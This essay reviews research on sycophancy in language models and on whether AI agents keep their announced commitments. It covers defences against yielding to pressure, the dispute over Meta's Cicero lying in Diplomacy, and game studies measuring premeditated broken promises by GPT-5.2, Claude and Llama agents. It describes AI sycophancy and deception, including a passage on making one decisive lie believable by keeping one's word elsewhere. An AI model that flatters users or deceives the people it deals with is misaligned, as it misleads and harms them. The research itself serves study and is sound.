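### How sycophancy differs from being persuaded

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards the position of the person it is talking to, whether or not that position is correct. It differs from being persuaded because the model changes its position to match what someone wants, not in response to a reason it was given. The discounts Claude gave as a shopkeeper look more like sycophancy, and Anthropic suspects they came from training Claude to be a helpful assistant.

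When a demand comes with an argument, it is hard to tell which one a model yielded to, but researchers can remove one or the other. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) removed the argument in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B trivia questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, although the reply conveyed only that someone disagreed.

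Suttle and Lillis showed each judge the same argument in two ways, either with the facts of the case or as a user's reply to the judge's earlier verdict. Four configurations of Claude changed their verdicts in 11 to 44% of cases when the argument came with the facts, but in 55 to 88% when it seemed to come from a user who disagreed with them. Better reasons can't explain the increase, because the argument was identical. GPT-5.1 was instead slightly more likely to keep a verdict once it had seen that verdict. Suttle and Lillis think that hearing two advocates largely removes this problem, because there is no single user to agree with.

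Bayes' rule, which calculates how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, offers a standard for judging how far an agent ought to move. Suppose Mara's agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the piano needs repair, and Tom produces a technician's report that says it does. If technicians report a fault in 80% of pianos that need repair and 20% of those that don't, the agent should raise its estimate to

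(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

If Tom then repeats the report more forcefully, the estimate should stay at 63%. An agent that moves to 90% has overreacted, and one that moves only to 40% has underreacted.

*BASIL* (2025) compares models to this standard. Social pressure increased the error of models that were already changing their estimates too much. It usually reduced the error of models that were changing them too little, but only by accident. An agent that is both stubborn and sycophantic may therefore appear to have good judgment in a test where the other side happens to be right.

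Sycophancy is hard to remove without side effects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that sycophancy and useful changes of mind depend on some of the same internal components of a model, so suppressing one may suppress the other. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives the same warning in its title. It uses evidence copied word for word from Wikipedia, which helps separate a model's response to facts from its response to a persuasive style.

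### Defences that preserve good judgment

The simplest defence is to instruct a model to keep correct answers even when given persuasive arguments against them. Huang and colleagues tested this on questions where models had previously given way. GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60% to 95%, and Llama 3.3-70B's from 13% to 39%. Training on 400 examples of resisting persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance to 99% but left the Llama model's at 14%. Neither result shows better judgment, because every argument in the test was for a false answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly.

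When Huang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence with each answer, resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by about 19 percentage points on average. The researchers had expected stating confidence to make models firmer, as it can in people. The ratings may still be useful as a warning, because a model's stated confidence tended to decline over several rounds before it gave in. Zhao and colleagues reduced yielding to wrong answers with a prompt that told the listener to examine the logic and evidence of each message, but they acknowledge that the prompt can also suppress useful changes of mind.

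Tan and colleagues measured both effects. They either instructed Llama-3.1-8B to be cautious but accept correct information, or trained it in one of two ways. One trained version learned only to resist false arguments, and the other learned from examples of both resisting false arguments and accepting true ones.

| Defence | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: correct answers abandoned |
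|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Cautious instruction | 99% | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Training to resist | 14% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced training | 89% | 74% | 70% | 14% |

Training the model to resist persuasion produced something close to agent C, which never yields. Balanced training worked very well on safety questions, where the model kept most of its correct answers and still accepted nearly as many corrections as before. It helped much less on knowledge questions, perhaps because a small model can recognise an unsafe answer from its wording but can't recognise a false claim about something it never learned.

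Stengel-Eskin and colleagues developed a similar method a year earlier. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn, so that each debate branched. Each reply earned a point if it was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples in which the model should resist and in which it should accept.

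They tested the models on new debates, half of which called for keeping an answer and half for accepting a correction. Before training, Llama-3.1-70B kept 55% of its correct answers and accepted 62% of corrections. Balanced training raised these figures to 80% and 69%. When trained only to resist, the model accepted 14% of corrections and kept no more of its correct answers than before training (51%, with wide variation between training runs). In the "Are you sure?" test, the model with balanced training lost no accuracy.

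The trained models may not have learned to judge arguments. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues analysed a smaller model with the same training, they could predict about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay from how likely it considered each of the two answers. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference, which protects the model against bluster. But a model that decides this way is checking claims against its own knowledge, which works for trivia but much less well for the condition of a particular piano or the urgency of a particular buyer. No one has yet shown that balanced training improves the deals an agent makes.

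Outside checks can supply the missing knowledge. In the second phase of the shop experiment, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper an AI manager to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. It helped more to require the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting either. The shopkeeper could also always see what it had paid for its stock.

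Anthropic changed several things at once, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so the shop's better results can't be credited to the procedure alone. But unlike training an agent to resist persuasion, the procedure blocks bad arguments without blocking good ones. If Mara's agent had to get the piano inspected and look up local prices before lowering its price, Tom would still get a discount for his point about the hammers, but not for his imaginary dealer.

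## Whether an agent's words must match its actions

An agent can look up the local price of a piano, but it has to predict what the other side will do from what that side says and has done before. One view is that an agent whose words don't match its actions lacks communicative competence, the ability to inform, coordinate and influence others with language that matches what one will do. The opposing view is that in a contest, a planned mismatch can be very skilful communication.

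### What a promise expresses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a speech act as roughly something a person can do by saying that they are doing it. For example, Mara can make a promise by saying "I promise to hold the piano until Friday". Convincing is not a speech act, because Mara can't convince Tom just by saying "I convince you". Unlike promising, persuading Tom requires his cooperation.

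A promise also expresses an intention. In the entry's example, it is absurd to say that one promises to read *Middlemarch* but does not intend to. The philosopher John Searle called this requirement the sincerity condition. An insincere promise is still a promise, so if Mara says she will hold the piano while planning to sell it on Thursday, Tom can still complain that she broke her word. But her promise influences him only because he assumes she means it.

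The sincerity condition depends on what the speaker intends when speaking. If Mara meant to hold the piano but had to sell it early to pay a vet's bill, she was sincere but still broke a commitment. The formula that Wongkamjan and colleagues used for broken commitments counts her case the same as one in which she never meant to hold the piano. Because it is also unclear whether language models have intentions, researchers use substitutes, such as the orders a program has planned or a plan that a model writes before sending a message.

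### How much a listener learns

The other argument for matching words to actions is about information. Suppose Germany thinks there is a 50% chance that England will support its fleet's move into Sweden, and England then announces that it will. Let *a* be how often England makes this announcement when it is going to give the support, and *b* how often it does so when it is not. By Bayes' rule, Germany's new estimate should be

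0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.5*b*)

| Announces support when it will give it (*a*) | Announces support when it won't (*b*) | Germany's estimate after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

If England makes the announcement 90% of the time whatever it is going to do, Germany learns nothing from it. A speaker whose announcements carry no information can't use them to persuade a listener who knows this. If *b* is 30% instead, the announcement raises Germany's estimate to 75%, and its absence lowers the estimate to 12.5%.

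In the last row of the table, England usually says the opposite of what it will do, yet its messages are as informative as an honest England's, provided Germany knows its habit. Words must be reliably connected to actions to be informative, but they don't have to match them. Matching is still by far the most practical connection, because a stranger who shares the language can use it straight away.

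The table also shows that a lie is more believable from a player that is usually honest. Germany gives a false announcement a 75% chance of being true if *b* is 30%, but a 90% chance if *b* is 10%. If England plans to deceive Germany on one decisive turn, it should therefore keep its word on most of the others.

### When a mismatch is skilful

Playing many games well involves misleading opponents. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed people into folding. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops to one area to distract opponents from its real plans. Diplomacy's rules also treat lying as part of the game.

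These examples only partly support the case for planned mismatches. A bet or a troop movement isn't a promise, so it has no sincerity condition to violate. Two poker players also have nothing to gain from cooperating, whereas a Diplomacy player who lies to an ally may need that ally later in the game. Commerce is usually closer to Diplomacy, since a supplier that lies about a delivery date to win an order may lose the customer.

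Still, a good lie has to serve a plan. If England wants Denmark, it may promise Germany support in Sweden so that Germany sends its fleet there and leaves Denmark empty. An agent that promises support merely because players often do so at that point in a game is neither honest nor cunning. That is poor communication under both views, so it matters whether an agent's words are connected to its plans.

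### Deceit, changes of mind and empty words

Suppose England promises Germany support in Sweden and attacks Denmark instead. England may have deceived Germany, changed its mind, or said something that had nothing to do with its plans. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by finding out what England planned when it spoke. To distinguish them fully, they would also need to know what England would have said in other circumstances.

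| Explanation | Plan when England spoke | If England had planned something else | If deceiving Germany had brought no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | Support Germany | It would have said something else | It would have said the same |
| Planned deceit | Attack Denmark | It might have said the same | It would probably have said something else |
| Empty words | Could be either | It would have said the same | It would have said the same |

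If a record of England's plan shows that it already meant to attack when it promised support, a later change of mind can't explain the broken promise. The record can't distinguish deceit from empty words, because the plan and the promise may differ in both cases. Changing the plan to see whether the promise changes isn't enough either, since England would also have promised support if it had meant to keep its word. The most useful test is whether England stops making false promises when they no longer help it.

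### The dispute over Cicero

Meta described Cicero as largely honest, but Park and colleagues read transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar". In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this was premeditated deception and not a change of mind, because Cicero had planned the betrayal with Germany before it made its deal with England.

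They treat another episode as a betrayal rather than a planned lie. Cicero, again playing France, agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first.

The researchers who retested Cicero in 2024 see it differently. One of them, Jonathan May, described its messages as unconnected to what it was doing and told Lee that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". If he is right, it would be wrong to admire or condemn its false promises as clever lies.

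Park and colleagues infer Cicero's plan from its messages to Germany. If those messages did not reflect its plans, they are weak evidence that it had already decided to betray England. The promise to England was also conditional, and Cicero planned its messages only around the current turn's moves, so it may have had no plan for what to do if someone invaded later. The examples are also selected, so they can't show how often Cicero behaved this way.

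May's reading also has problems. It is hard to reconcile with Cicero's low rate of broken commitments, and it leaves out the filter that Meta added to stop Cicero from revealing its attacks. Such a filter could favour a reassuring message over one that reveals an attack, which is a kind of selection for deception even if nothing in the program represents an intention to deceive.

Some of Cicero's messages were clearly not based on a plan. After its servers had been down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues point out that this lie may have helped it pass as human. But Cicero learned to write from human players' messages, and imitation is enough to explain the excuse. Most plausibly, Cicero's statements about its next moves usually reflected its plans, while its other statements often did not.

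Researchers could settle much of this, because they can still run Cicero. They would first need to check which orders its planner had chosen when it wrote to England. They could then replay the position with changes. If Cicero still promised to defend England when the North Sea didn't matter to its plans, the promise was probably empty. If it made the promise mainly when an attack depended on England being unprepared, that would be good evidence of deceit. They would need many positions and several replays of each, because Cicero's messages vary by chance.

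### Recording the plan, the announcement and the action

With language models, researchers can ask for the plan directly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In each round, the agents first wrote private plans, including the action they intended and what they would announce. They then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Finally, each agent privately chose an action. After every round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5.

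Let *p* be the action an agent plans, *s* the action it announces and *f* its final action. An announcement is broken if *f* differs from *s*. The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that also contradicted the plan:

(number of cases where *f* ≠ *s* and *s* ≠ *p*) / (number of cases where *f* ≠ *s*)

If an agent breaks 100 announcements and had already planned a different action in 80 of them, its premeditation rate is 80%. The researchers say they exclude cases where the final action matches neither the announcement nor the plan, but their formula as written would include them. This discrepancy matters only in games with more than two possible actions.

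The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The premeditation rate is in brackets.

| Game | What each agent decides | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the group splits the bill | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if under half the group goes | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
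| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to give up a small gain to save everyone from a larger loss | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | How many tokens to pay into a shared pool | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | How hard to work when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% (none broken) | 25.0% (75%) |

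Break rates ranged from 0% to 98.6% across the three models and six games. No single model covered that whole range, but each varied so much between games that it makes little sense to call any of them honest or dishonest in general. Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is also due in large part to the game's payoffs. Once everyone has announced the highest effort, any agent that does less earns less, so the announcement is what Farrell and Rabin would call self-committing.

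About four in five of all the broken announcements contradicted the agent's own private plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only about 4% of the announcements it broke, so it usually seems to have changed course after hearing the others. This may not have been a change of mind, because the private plan also had to cover how the agent would react to the others' announcements. An agent could have planned to switch if someone else volunteered.

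### What a written plan can show

A written plan is better evidence than a transcript of public messages, but the model still wrote it on request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan may not reflect the process that produces the model's choices, and they describe their measure as self-reported premeditation.

The set-up may also make the plans look more decisive than they were. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which could suggest to a model that the two might differ. The researchers then showed the agent its plan again before it announced anything and before it acted. An agent that wrote "announce cheap, order expensive" may have done so just because the plan was there to copy, and might have kept its word if it had never written one.

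To help test this, researchers could hide the plan from the agent after the first stage and see whether its announcements and actions still fit the plan. They could also show the agent a plan it had not written. If its actions followed the substitute, that would show that the plan's text strongly influences what the agent does, whatever it had intended.

### Promises that the models did not choose

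The same group had earlier tested promises without a private plan. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models single-round versions of the same six games, with three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. The models broke 56.6% of these promises on average. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B broke the fewest, at 29.4%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash the most, at 68.2%.

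The researchers assigned the promises so that every model would face the same choices, and they covered every possible combination of announcements. This makes comparisons fair, but it is like telling Mara that she has promised to hold the piano and then asking when she will sell it. No model had formed an intention and expressed it, so the sincerity condition hardly applies.

The design also explains many of the numbers. In Public Goods, a player maximises its own payoff by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. An agent that always contributed nothing, regardless of its assigned promise, would keep the one promise in six that was zero and break the other five, or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both broke 83%. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent that always ordered the expensive dish would break half its promises, and both models broke half. They behaved as if the announcement did not exist,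 which is different from trying to deceive someone.

Their explanations fit this interpretation. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for how aware the agent seemed of breaking its promise. In 54% of cases, the reasoning either didn't mention the announcement (about half of all cases) or mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it (4%). That share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano, and it was above half for only four of the nine models.

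If a model's reasoning doesn't mention that it is breaking a promise, that is only weak evidence that the model is unaware of it, because the prompt asked for brief reasoning and some companies filter their models' visible reasoning. Written reasoning can also contradict what a model does. In one case, Qwen3-30B explained that taking any fish would violate its promise and that zero was therefore the best choice, but its recorded action was to take five.

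### Why a break rate shows neither harm nor skill

Breaking a promise sometimes helps everyone. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three agents share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. One has promised to take two fish, and the others four each. If all three keep their promises, the total is ten fish, so the lake collapses and they get nothing. If the first agent takes only one, it gets one fish and the others get four each.

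The researchers therefore sorted the broken promises by who gained and who lost, assuming that the other players kept theirs. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The gap suggests some restraint, but the two kinds of opportunity arose mostly in different games, so part of the gap may come from how hard each game was to work out.

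The contrast is even clearer in the three-stage games. In the Diner's Dilemma, each of five diners gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke almost the same share of their announcements in this game. The GPT-5.2 agents said they would order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2 points. The Llama agents did the reverse, which was odd but did the group no harm, and they earned 2.99 points on average.

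A lower break rate doesn't always mean better behaviour. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. The rate fell because they started announcing that they would order the expensive dish. They ordered it throughout and kept earning 2 points, so they had not become more cooperative. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they went through the same change, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 although nobody was better off.

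A high break rate also doesn't show that an agent is good at deceiving. A successful lie makes someone believe it and act in a way that benefits the liar. GPT-5.2's lies about dinner did neither. Its agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.17, close to the lowest possible, and earned the same as if they had honestly announced the expensive dish. To measure skill at deception, researchers would have to record what listeners expected before and after each announcement, and compare the speaker's payoff with what an honest announcement would have brought.

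### When models read announcements differently

Announcements can do more harm when the agents run on different models. Shi and colleagues had one Llama agent play the Diner's Dilemma with four agents running on another model. Among GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.82 points a round and the others 2.37. Among Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made the Llama agent's results worse.

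The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments, so it orders cheaply when others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. If this is right, two companies' agents could each behave sensibly by their own standards, and one company could still lose a lot of money. A company wouldn't find this susceptibility by testing its agent only against copies of itself.

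The reason for these losses is less clear. In all-Llama groups, the agents ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one, which agents that believed the announcements would not do. Another measure was how often one model's action matched the other's announcements. Llama matched GPT-5.2's in 52% of cases and GPT-5.2 matched Llama's in 43%, a modest difference in the expected direction. With Claude the difference was reversed, as Llama matched Claude's in 55% of cases and Claude matched Llama's in 80%. This measure is hard to interpret, because an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match anyone who announces it. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents did better, averaging 4.38 points against about 1.5.

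A cleaner test would give Llama scripted announcements and vary only their content. If it ordered cheaply more often after hearing "cheap" from strangers, it would be relying on their words. Another test, which Shi and colleagues suggest as future work, would be to tell every agent that announcements are not binding and see whether the gap closes.

### Messages that help without being true

Messages can also change behaviour without reliably predicting what the speaker will do. Lorè and colleagues found that small models played more steadily when they exchanged messages, but this doesn't show whether an agent did what it said, because an agent that promised one thing and steadily did another would count as perfectly stable.

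The messages raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round, depending on the game, on a scale of 0 to 5. But their content was not always the reason. In the replays with dummy text, a real message from the partner steadied Qwen's next choices by 21 percentage points more than irrelevant text presented as the partner's. For Falcon, another model, plain irrelevant text worked about as well as a real message.

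How a model responded to a message also depended on what its partner had just done. Lorè and colleagues compared messages about mutual benefit with messages about putting oneself first. For two of the models, the kind of message that made play steadier after one of the partner's moves made it less steady after the other. This suggests that the sender's record affects how even small models respond to a message, but it doesn't show that they use the record to judge whether the sender is telling the truth.

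### What an apology predicts

Apologies often imply a promise to behave better. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep that promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's decision and message, and asked both for their next move. The study covered 8,640 games with four models.

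After Claude Opus 4.8 had defected against a partner who cooperated, it was more likely to cooperate next if it apologised (about 73% of cases) than if it did not (41%). For Mistral Large 3, an apology could instead predict less cooperation. After both players had defected, it cooperated in 49% of cases when it apologised and 94% when it did not.

An agent's words can match its actions and still give a listener almost no information. After defecting against a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time, and then cooperated in 96% and 99% of cases respectively. Because the apologies were so common, they couldn't help a partner identify the rare cases in which the model didn't cooperate. The apologies also didn't convince their partners. Gemini's partner, another copy of Gemini, cooperated only 46% of the time.

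Some mismatches were mistakes. In one exchange, a Claude agent proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing option A, which was the option for defecting. Both then chose it. The agent did what it had proposed, but its message described the action wrongly. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not treat any of the mismatches as proof of deceit, because a confused description, an inconsistent choice and a deliberate lie can look the same to an observer.

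In a second experiment, an agent could back its apology by taking on some of its partner's penalty points, but doing so did not guarantee that either player would cooperate. After exploiting a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 games, and both players cooperated in all 29. Claude took on points in 14 games, and both players cooperated in only three of them. Both cooperated in nine of the 16 games in which Claude apologised without taking on points. Mistral took on points in all 30 games but cooperated in only 18, and its partner cooperated in just one.

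The payments were not a strong test of costly signals, because the models chose when to pay and the points had no effect after the next move, which ended the game. But the results give a company little reason to trust another firm's agent just because it apologises and offers a refund. After making the same gesture, one model cooperated every time and another about a third of the time, so the company would need to know that model's record.
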